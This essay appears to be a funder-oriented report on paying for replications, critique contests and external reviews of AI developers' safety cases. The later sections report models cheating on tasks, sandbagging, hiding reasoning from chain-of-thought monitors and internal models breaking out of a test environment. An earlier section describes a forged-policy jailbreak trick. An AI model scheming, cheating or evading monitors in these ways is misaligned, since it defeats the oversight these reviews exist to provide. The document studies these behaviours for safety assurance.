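In ERROR's first review, Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, examined a paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa that included a survey of earlier studies. Poldrack rechecked 10% of those studies and found small mistakes, such as wrongly copied values, none of which affected the result. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all the studies. In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, he says that they found more mistakes and made some new ones. He calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error and never caught it.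 Nature reports that he also estimated a 96% chance that at least one error had escaped ERROR's review.

ERROR planned 100 reviews in four years. By July 2025 it had published four, one of which found a major error affecting a core conclusion. By April 2026, with more than half the time gone, it had published nine and had turned to a new journal to offer reviewers a publication.

One cause of the delay is that ERROR reviews a paper only if its author agrees. Elson defends this rule in *The ERROR project*, a letter published on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Reviewers need authors' help because most authors do not share their data and code, and Elson also wants other researchers to tolerate the project. By August 2024, ERROR had selected 134 papers and 17 authors had agreed. At that rate, it would have to select nearly 800 papers to get its 100 reviews.

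The consent rule also biases the findings. Authors who suspect their work is sloppy have good reason to ignore the email, so the papers that ERROR reviews are probably better than average.

But consent cannot be the whole explanation. In 2024 the project had permission to review 17 papers, and twenty months later it had finished only nine reviews. Reviewers are also hard to find.

Low pay is the obvious explanation, but it applies less to postdoctoral researchers than to professors. A postdoc on $58,000 a year earns about $29 an hour, so the full fee equals the pay for a 40-hour week. Wessel thought $1,000 would be enough to get a postdoc to look for a mistake in a prominent paper. It would do much less to attract a professor, and Poldrack says he took part because it "sounded fun".

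The people whom the fee would tempt also have the most to fear. Hussey, one of the project's founders, told Nature that suitable reviewers are often doctoral students or postdocs, who may damage their prospects by casting doubt on a more senior researcher's work. Authors also worry about junior researchers. Wessel offered a paper he had written alone, partly so that no former student without a permanent job would share the blame for an error.

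Skilled reviewers are also scarce. According to Hussey, a reviewer may need more technical knowledge than the author, because they must know which mistakes are likely. They must also have no conflict of interest with the author, which in a small specialty rules out many of the people who know the methods best. Hussey has taught a master's course on finding errors since 2023, but such courses will take years to produce many reviewers.

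The lack of career credit seems to me to matter at least as much as the money. SCORE and the Replication Games drew hundreds of people by promising co-authorship, and their papers appeared in Nature. Being one of several hundred authors also makes it harder for an offended colleague to retaliate. The comparison is imperfect because a day at the Games takes less work and is more sociable than reviewing a paper alone. Still, it suggests that ERROR's new journal is a sensible experiment, and that doubling the fee would achieve less than a funder might hope.

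A journal devoted to rechecks may not be enough either. Zimmer (2026) reports in the New York Times that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated an AI study and failed to match its results. A journal rejected her paper for lacking novelty. A journal devoted to rechecks would have accepted it, but Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the US National Institutes of Health, told Zimmer that more places to publish replications would not by themselves make universities value them when hiring. An AI funder can avoid part of this problem by employing reviewers directly, so their next job does not depend on a university committee.

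### Replication contracts at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, tried hiring laboratories to replicate studies. It offered its grant holders up to $50,000 per study for this. NIH's *Funded Research*, last reviewed in November 2025, lists eight awards, five of them for replications by independent contractors, and names Emory University as the contractor.

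Critics objected to two of the original rules. The first required applicants to hand over their methods and materials as soon as an award began, so in practice scientists could apply only to have their own work repeated. Scientists whose results most needed checking were the least likely to apply. The second was that NIH had said it would not make the results of the repeat study public without the original researcher's consent.

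The second rule could make the published record worse than no record at all. Suppose the contractor repeats ten studies and five fail. If the researchers release only the five successes, readers will see no failures and may trust the next study from the same field more. A funder should settle the right to publish in the contract, while everyone still hopes for a good result.

NIH has proposed a much larger programme, *R3PEATS*, which would spend $175 million over five years from the 2027 fiscal year. Of this, $100 million would go to replication centres, which would repeat high-impact biomedical studies at several sites and share the results openly. Expert reviewers would assess the proposed projects on their merits, so the scientists whose work needs checking would no longer make the choice. Another $40 million would go to studying what makes research replicable and testing incentives for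 it, and $27.5 million to education and outreach.

At the cancer project's average of $30,000 per experiment, $100 million would pay for over 3,000 replications. The centres would complete far fewer, because they would repeat each study at more than one site and also pay for buildings, equipment and permanent staff.

In April 2026, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya told Zimmer that the agency would identify key ideas in different fields, award grants to replicate them, and set up a journal for the results. Berg called the plans "painfully naïve" and thought they could work only if the government made expensive commitments lasting many years. Berg's warning applies to AI funders too, because a checker who gives up other work to learn the job needs to know there will be a second contract.

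### Rechecking AI safety evidence

A funder could use most of SCORE's procedure unchanged: a plan written in advance, comments from the developer before anyone knows the result, an independent editor and an agreed standard of success. But some features of AI evidence make it harder to recheck than evidence in social science.

The most serious problem is secrecy. A psychologist who distrusts a paper can recruit new participants without asking its author, but an outsider who distrusts a developer's test of an unreleased model cannot get the model and may not even know which tasks the test contained. So the checker, like ERROR, usually depends on consent, and developers will agree most readily when they are confident of the result. A funder can discourage refusals by sending every large developer the same request and publishing who accepted. The contract can let a developer remove details that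 would help an attacker, but should not let it suppress the conclusion.

Checkers of AI safety evidence also have less time than SCORE had. SCORE published its main results in 2026, seven years after it began and at least seven years after the papers it tested were published. A developer may replace a model within months. Reproduction is possible in that time because it requires only the model's saved answers and the marking code, and a small team can do much of it in a day. Replication requires the model itself, so a funder should ask the developer to keep the tested version available to checkers after it leaves the market.

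If the old version of a model is no longer available, a checker can run the tests on its successor, but a different score would not show that the original result was wrong. Tyner and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a 2009 political study that used President Obama as an example. Someone repeating the study today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on which features of the example the original claim relied on. Similarly, a claim about one version's refusals may not apply to the next, but a claim about how well a test measures hacking ability should hold for both.

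Qualified people are even scarcer and more expensive in AI safety than in psychology. At METR's top salary of $503,000, ERROR's full fee would buy less than five hours of work. But people who aren't AI specialists could recheck plenty of safety evidence. An economist with years of experience finding coding errors in surveys could check a survey of a developer's staff, and a medical statistician would see at once that the hacking trial was too small. Brodeur matches people to methods they already know, which suggests recruiting checkers by the type of evidence. Checkers from outside AI would also have less reason than AI researchers to worry about offending a future employer.

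AI systems can now do some of the checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduced a test of how well AI models find errors in studies of government policy. By February 2026, the best models found about 83% of the errors, up from around 30% about eighteen months earlier. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in the part of the test that covers single errors. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

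Those figures measure how many errors a model catches. The researchers measured false alarms with an earlier model, so a funder can't tell from the 99% how many of Codex 5.6 Sol's warnings a person would have to read and dismiss. The test also used policy studies, which look quite different from some safety evidence, such as transcripts of an AI agent's actions. Neither a person nor a model can find the two missing amateurs by checking a spreadsheet that somebody has already cleaned.

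When AI does the checking, it also matters which company made the model. Anthropic would hesitate to give its confidential test results to an OpenAI model, and outsiders would have reason to discount an OpenAI model's check of OpenAI's own evidence. The funder could instead choose a model with publicly available weights and have it run on a computer in the developer's office, which would keep the evidence there. That model may catch fewer errors than the best commercial one.

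If machines can find most errors in code and arithmetic for a few dollars, funders should stop paying experts to look for them. The money would do more good paying someone to compare the developer's spreadsheet with the original logs, or funding a hacking trial with 400 people.

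## Running prize contests for critiques

A prize contest can reach people the funder has never heard of. One of them may be the person best able to spot a gap in reasoning that rechecking figures cannot expose, such as the hacking trial's two-day limit.

Suppose the developer publishes its hacking case, and a funder offers $50,000 for the best critique submitted within two months. Judges rank the entries, and the best one wins the money even if the case is sound and the entry only corrects a minor detail. A bounty would pay only for demonstrated flaws that met its terms, but it might pay ten people for ten flaws.

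A bounty with a deadline can still go unclaimed, unlike a prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) ran for two months and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, but OpenAI could have kept the money if every attempt had failed. Because a prize contest always has a winner, outsiders learn little from the win itself, so the judges have to explain how serious the winning criticism is.

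### Why a prize can reach strangers

The funder could hire a reviewer instead of running a contest. Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit it with the first formal analysis of how the choice among them should depend on what researchers know that their sponsor doesn't. A contract suits a funder who can describe the work and identify the best people to do it. A prize is open to people the funder could not have identified, but the funder has to be able to judge what they deliver.

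Prizes are especially useful when the scarce thing is an idea. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) describes a 2002 contest in which Google asked for a program that did "something interesting" with its library of web pages. The winner found a way to limit searches to a geographic area. Any programmer could have built this once somebody had thought of it. Similarly, anyone can see that two days is too short for the hacking trial once a critic has pointed it out.

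Suppose the $50,000 contest has 100 potential entrants. Ten already know of a flaw, perhaps because they have run similar trials, and only need to write it up. The other 90 would start from scratch. Everyone's time is worth $75 an hour.

| | Already knows of a flaw | Starts from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 10 | 40 |
| Cost of that time | $750 | $3,000 |
| Chance of winning | 5.5% | 0.5% |
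| Expected pay | $2,750 | $250 |
| Expected gain or loss | +$2,000 | −$2,750 |

On average, entering pays only for the ten entrants with something to say. Like many of the hunters in Anthropic's first bounty test, the other 90 would need a reason other than the likely pay. Together, the 100 entrants do 3,700 hours of work worth $277,500, and 99 of them earn nothing.

Losing entries can still be useful, however, because critics may each find a different fault, unlike firms racing to invent the same drug. The charity evaluator GiveWell counted 100 separate suggestions in the 49 entries to its 2022 contest. Effort is wasted mainly when many people find the same fault, or when nobody reads the losing entries closely enough to use them.

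A funder can reduce the waste by asking for outlines first. Maurer and Scotchmer describe a NASA institute that paid up to $75,000 to explore an idea and up to $500,000 to develop it further. In the $50,000 contest, 100 outlines at five hours each would take 500 hours. The funder could give $1,000 to each of the ten best and spend the remaining $40,000 on 533 hours of work developing the strongest of them. This fits Gallini and Scotchmer's conclusion that when several firms could do the work, the best arrangement combines fixed payments with prizes.

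It is less clear whether to offer one large prize or several small ones. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) shows that more unequal prizes can raise or lower effort, depending on how common able entrants are. A winner-takes-all prize works best if each extra hour of work is no harder for an entrant than the last. But people get tired, and a funder of critiques usually cares more about entrants finding a variety of faults than about the greatest total effort. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) finds that, for some patterns of luck in the results, a sponsor can do without ranking entrants and pay the same bonus to everyone who meets a quality standard. GiveWell combined the two approaches by giving large prizes to the best entries and $500 to every other entry that met its criteria.

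### Five contests and what followed

GiveWell's 2022 contest asked for critiques of the calculations it uses to compare charities. That year, the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, also held a contest for criticism of itself. *Announcing a contest* (2022) promised at least $100,000 in prizes. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, sought essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

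OpenAI's contest came closest to testing a safety argument. In August 2025 the company gave people three weeks to find new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights it had just published. According to OpenAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), each team could submit up to five findings. NIH's *Replication Prize* (2025) rewarded teams that had already made replication part of their work, and ideas about which medical research most needed repeating, but it did not pay for new checks.

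| Contest | Entries | Prize money | Average per entry | Judges | Winners | Effect on the sponsor's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, 2022 | 49 | $99,500 | $2,030 | GiveWell | 10, plus 39 participation prizes | Small changes to estimates expected |
| Effective altruism, 2022 | 341 | $120,000 | $350 | A panel, several of them affiliated with the Centre for Effective Altruism | 31 | No single organisation had to act |
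| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 135 | $225,000 | $1,670 | A panel, not named in the results | 6 | None named in the results |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over 600 | $500,000 | About $800 | Three from OpenAI, four from outside | 10 | Too late to change released copies |
| NIH, 2025–26 | Not given | Up to $850,000 | Unknown | Federal employees | 35 | Ideas for future replications |

At $75 an hour, the average payment in the effective altruism contest covered less than five hours' work. GiveWell's covered 27 hours.

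At least one winner, Alex Bates, described himself as a relative outsider to effective altruism. He rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and criticised its treatment of uncertainty. He won $25,000 in the effective altruism contest for this and a companion piece, $5,000 from GiveWell, and another $25,000 from Open Philanthropy for an essay on AI risk. At least one other winner already worked in the field. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, was among the ten winners of OpenAI's contest and promoted its product when announcing the result.

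GiveWell has the clearest record of using the critiques it received. It expected one winning entry to change its estimate for a water chlorination programme by roughly 5 to 10%. It also expected the contest to move some money between programmes, but not to add or remove any recommended charity. The EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* page lists two follow-ups: a plan for handling uncertainty and a response to an entry about iron fortification in India.

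The criticism that mattered most to GiveWell came before the contest, when three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the benefits of treating children for worms fade over time. GiveWell's model held them constant. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate by 10 to 30%, and thought the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. It gave the institute $20,000 for inspiring the contest.

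Something similar happened at Open Philanthropy. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) reported a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament it had run before the contest opened. He called the tournament the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. Two cases are weak evidence, but in both the most valued challenge came from a research organisation, not an entrant. A funder should therefore be cautious about paying for contests with money that would otherwise support such organisations.

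OpenAI's contest came too late to affect the release of gpt-oss-20b, but some findings applied more widely. At the closing workshop, one team presented a trick that added forged reasoning about an invented policy to a request, for example that users with a lucky coin may receive restricted information. ndurner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the trick also worked on o4-mini, whose weights OpenAI had not released.

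In May, NIH (2026) announced 35 prizes, 20 of which were for ideas and worth up to $5,000 each. One winner had noticed that a study of children with Crohn's disease, cited 1,800 times, recorded five kinds of treatment but never tested their effects. The prize did not fund that test, and NIH funds replications through other programmes. But a funder of AI scrutiny could use the same short format, with entries of up to 1,000 words and a page of references, to learn which claims deserve an expensive review.

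### When sponsors judge their own critics

A sponsor that judges criticism of itself may favour polite or familiar entries, even if the judges are honest. Suppose an entrant can spend either 20 hours on a modest correction with a 10% chance of winning $20,000, or 100 hours on an objection to the sponsor's whole approach. The objection would need a 50% chance of winning the same prize to pay as well per hour, and few objections to the judges' basic assumptions have odds that good.

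The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* that the effective altruism contest took the movement's core assumptions for granted and signalled to critics not to attack them. He still thought the contest was worth running, as long as nobody mistook it for the deeper criticism he wanted. The judges gave him an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

One entry's failure to win is more troubling. It argued that the movement's reliance on money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, created conflicts of interest that the movement had not acknowledged. At least one judge thought the post worth highlighting. FTX collapsed within weeks of the results, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The entry had not predicted that, and 310 entries lost, so the result does not prove bias. But one would expect judges inside a movement to undervalue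 this kind of criticism.

Other results count against the suspicion. One of the top prizes in the same contest, worth $20,000, went to a critique of how the movement usually reasons about future populations. Open Philanthropy, which spends heavily on reducing AI risk, gave prizes to the essays *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.

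GiveWell and the effective altruism panel both rewarded the same two criticisms of GiveWell, so their awards can be roughly compared. The panel gave Bates's review and its companion piece five times as much as GiveWell gave the review alone, but it gave the deworming critique $1,000, while GiveWell gave it $20,000. A criticized organization may be reluctant to admit a fault, but it also knows best which faults affect its decisions.

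AI developers have more to lose than these sponsors did. GiveWell can revise an estimate without losing revenue, but a developer that accepts a serious criticism may have to delay a product. A developer also influences the outcome by choosing the question. Weedon (2025) observed in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that OpenAI asked only for new vulnerabilities, without making clear which known ones it had dealt with. Under the challenge's scoring rules, a duplicate of a known flaw earned no points for novelty, even if OpenAI had never fixed it.

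### Making the judging more trustworthy

Outside judges are the most obvious remedy. Four of OpenAI's seven judges came from outside the company, including people from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Anthropic. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* went further in 2025, because no single company judged attacks on its own product. Contestants attacked AI agents without knowing which models powered them, judges came from the British and American government institutes, and several developers shared the cost with the British institute.

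Outside judges from the same small field may still share the sponsor's assumptions. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who won a prize in the effective altruism contest, suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to the movement. For the hacking case, a funder could appoint a medical statistician and a professional penetration tester, and let a known critic of the developer choose a third judge.

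Published scoring rules help entrants decide whether to take part, but the rules must suit the criticism the funder wants. OpenAI scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and method. A critic who pointed out that the hacking trial was too short would do badly on reproducibility. NIH's rules for ideas are a better model. They gave up to ten points for a well-supported explanation of the question, ten for its likely impact and five for clarity. If the funder also publishes every entry's scores, outsiders can check whether the harshest critiques consistently got low marks.

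The developer should also have to reply in writing to the best entries by a fixed date. Answering hundreds of weak submissions would take too much work, so the requirement can be limited to a shortlist chosen by the outside judges. GiveWell's response to its two first-place entries is a useful example. GiveWell explained why it rejected a request to include a particular study, conceded that a calculation was probably wrong, and said which suggestions it still had to investigate. Before announcing a contest, a funder that does not control the developer should get the developer to promise to reply.

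Entrants also need to trust that the sponsor will pay. Gallini and Scotchmer warn that sponsors can easily invent reasons to withhold a prize, and even a well-meaning sponsor can run out of money. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, had announced a contest on AI risk before FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy (2023) hoped that its much smaller prizes would encourage people who had started work for that contest to publish that work. A funder can avoid the problem by placing the prize money with an independent body before entries open.

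Finally, funders should also offer prize money for confirming parts of an argument. GiveWell's participation prizes required a critique that proposed a change to its analysis, so someone who rebuilt a calculation and found it correct did not qualify. In the $50,000 contest, the funder could reserve $10,000 for the best evidence that a disputed step holds. An entrant might use records of real break-ins to show that most amateurs give up within two days, which would support the length of the hacking trial. Judges should require new evidence, since otherwise the easiest way to win this money would be to praise the developer.

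## Paying a review team to challenge a safety case

Some safety cases are too long or too confidential for a prize contest. A funder can instead pay a small team to spend weeks or months looking for faults in such a case. Few teams have done this, but several have described their work in detail, including the obstacles they faced.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It claims that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Proving that a model has no hidden goals is very hard, so DeepMind argued instead that Gemini would fail if it tried to act on them. The argument has two steps:

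1. To cause severe harm, a scheming AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is working in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind supported the first step with published research and its own analysis of possible threats. It supported the second with tests on tasks meant to stand in for real scheming. If the first step is wrong, the test results hardly matter, because a model might do severe harm without the abilities they measure. A reviewer can therefore seriously weaken this case without using Gemini.

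*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one such review. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

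The reviewers began with the scope. They could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it decided to deploy Gemini, or had written it only as research. They also could not tell whether the case covered a person misusing a scheming model, or harm from the model's honest mistakes. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

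Next they tried to describe the system. "The model" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory and safeguards. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The scope matters because a model that helps write code for Android can do far more damage than one that summarises research papers.

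The reviewers then listed ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm, and worked out four in detail. Some were direct, while in others one model weakened the company's defences and a later model took advantage. This could happen even if the first model wasn't scheming, because staff might come to rely on it too much and stop checking its work.

Two reviewers went through every element of the argument to find defeaters. Each took one branch and then criticised the other's work. Reviewers also formed their own views on several questions before discussing them, so that the first person to speak would not sway the others.

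### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and the need for stealth

The first step of DeepMind's argument was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers' most important finding was that the premise about humans had no case studies or data behind it, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company.

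They answered by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to a critical system made one bad change without trying to hide it, and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

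The CrowdStrike accident refutes DeepMind's premise as worded. Knight Capital is a weaker example, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind seems to have meant that oversight stops people who do harm deliberately, and neither accident fully refutes that. A saboteur has to work out which change would be disastrous and prepare it without making colleagues suspicious. Checks that miss an honest mistake might still catch some of that preparation.

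But a saboteur could submit a change that looks like an honest mistake, and a colleague who would miss the mistake would probably miss the sabotage too. The saboteur wouldn't need to stay hidden for long either, since Knight Capital lost its money in under an hour. The accidents are therefore good reason to doubt that exceptional stealth is always necessary, but they don't show how often a saboteur with ordinary stealth would succeed, because companies make huge numbers of changes and only the rare disasters become famous. A better counterexample would be an ordinary employee who did a billion dollars of damage on purpose.

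The review's main text does not say how DeepMind responded. One possible repair is to replace the general premise about humans with a specific claim about Google, such as that no single change by Gemini can reach all of a product's users before a staged trial. An auditor could check that claim against company records.

### How much the tests support

The reviewers also asked how strongly DeepMind's test results supported the second step. A result supports a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. In an invented example, a reviewer is 50% confident that Gemini lacks the stealth it would need inside Google, and thinks a model without that stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with the stealth would fail only 5% of the time, seeing Gemini fail should raise the reviewer's confidence to 95%. If a model with the stealth would fail half the time, confidence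 should rise only to about 66%.

A stealthy model might fail that often if the tests did not resemble real work, or if it was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities it would need in deployment. They did not publish numerical estimates because they considered them too subjective. The two reviewers who did this work found that it forced them to think about the evidence from several angles, but that its results were not directly useful.

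Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. In the first, the team argued that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish that it lacks a dangerous ability, particularly without proof that the model was not sandbagging. In the second, it questioned the comparison between AI systems and human employees, since an AI works faster and can produce more than people can read. In the third, it argued that DeepMind had examined the product but not the organisation around it. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect evidence about a company's processes as well as its product.

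These criticisms vary in weight, and none shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The team judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be unfair if DeepMind meant it only as research. DeepMind may also have done some of the supposedly missing work without publishing it. The reviewers also marked the case down for departing from the format of Assurance 2.0, a framework that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop. The objection about stealth is more serious because it applies whatever format DeepMind used.

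### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with much more help from the developer. The first review was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where sabotage means actions by the AI itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed in March and covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The third, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), appeared in May and considered whether the same model could cause a catastrophe by automating research.

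| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finished review | About 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Main non-public access | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, written answers, one independent staff interview | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Survey questions, internal review, summary of internal data |
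| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed that risk was very low | Agreed that risk was very low but not negligible | Agreed that risk was very low, but not that the report showed it |
| Effect of revisions on significant issues | Fell from 6 to 3 | 2 removed | 1 removed |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Review for confidential material | Redaction and veto | Redaction and veto |

The first review contains the clearest example of a question changing a safety argument. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including one about the chain of thought, which Anthropic's argument treated as a source of warning signs. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out anything incriminating. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated,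 found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but it had managed only one such interview when it published. Some disagreements remained. METR thought the model might pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing anything suspicious in its chain of thought. Anthropic wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it largely agreed with its reviewers but did not endorse all their concerns, and that it had published without waiting for consensus because the subject was urgent.

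In March, METR had two main objections. The first was that Anthropic's tests for hidden goals relied on artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models for cheating in exactly the same way. The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

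Respondents to that survey judged whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three people first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. Its reported result was that nobody thought the model could do this. METR noted in March that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five.

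In its May review, METR found a mistake it had missed in March. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also now had the survey form, on which the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would therefore have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was zero. On the form, Anthropic also told employees that the survey was a main input to its decision about the model's risk level, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, and removed that issue from an updated version of its review.

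METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. By May the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research, and METR had its own test results. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. A funder should therefore ask reviewers separately whether the argument supports its conclusion and whether they believe the conclusion, because someone who read only METR's answer to the second question would not learn how weak the argument was.

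### What the August report left out

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix safety problems. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. The increase counts only if it plausibly comes from AI automating the research.

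The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

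The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated the acceleration. Only someone with the private figures could have noticed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

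METR published its own measurement on the same day. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation gave 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The result is good evidence of acceleration, but it can't establish whether the true figure is above or below two.

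Readers also cannot recheck most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, since helping competitors accelerate could make AI more dangerous, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because the same information is commercially valuable.

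METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether redacted evidence had influenced them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from this how much they are taking on trust, though they still have to trust METR. In 2025, by contrast, METR had found that the redactions Anthropic had made to its own risk report were small and justified.

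Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. The timing alone does not show that METR's work prompted the change.

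### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, independent reviewers get access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how to design one, drawing mainly on two pilots. In the first, METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026. In the second, in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's internal models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

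The first choice is how long reviewers stay. A fixed period is easy to budget for, but nobody knows at the start how much material there will be to examine. The OpenAI visit was supposed to last two days. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because developers change their models and safeguards so often that findings soon go out of date. They point out that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

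Continuous assessment would need many skilled people. If each of four developers hosted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, the teams would need ten full-time reviewers, equal to 40% of METR's technical staff. Reviewers who share an office with the same people for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, or asking colleagues who work elsewhere to check their findings.

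Their standard is that reviewers should have the same access as employees who do similar work inside the company. Reviewers should be able to use the relevant systems, question staff and read internal records, and compare what they learn from each. The developer should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the reviewers. METR's pilot at Anthropic found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. At OpenAI, by contrast, the reviewers could not query the model involved in the incident.

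What a review team publishes can range from nothing to a detailed report of the evidence and reasoning. Announcing only that a review took place may be worse than publishing nothing if readers assume the developer passed. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, with the reviewers controlling the text. They also discuss exit clauses, which let a developer block publication of the findings and disclose only the review's purpose and dates. Such a clause might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but a funder paying to inform the public should not accept one.

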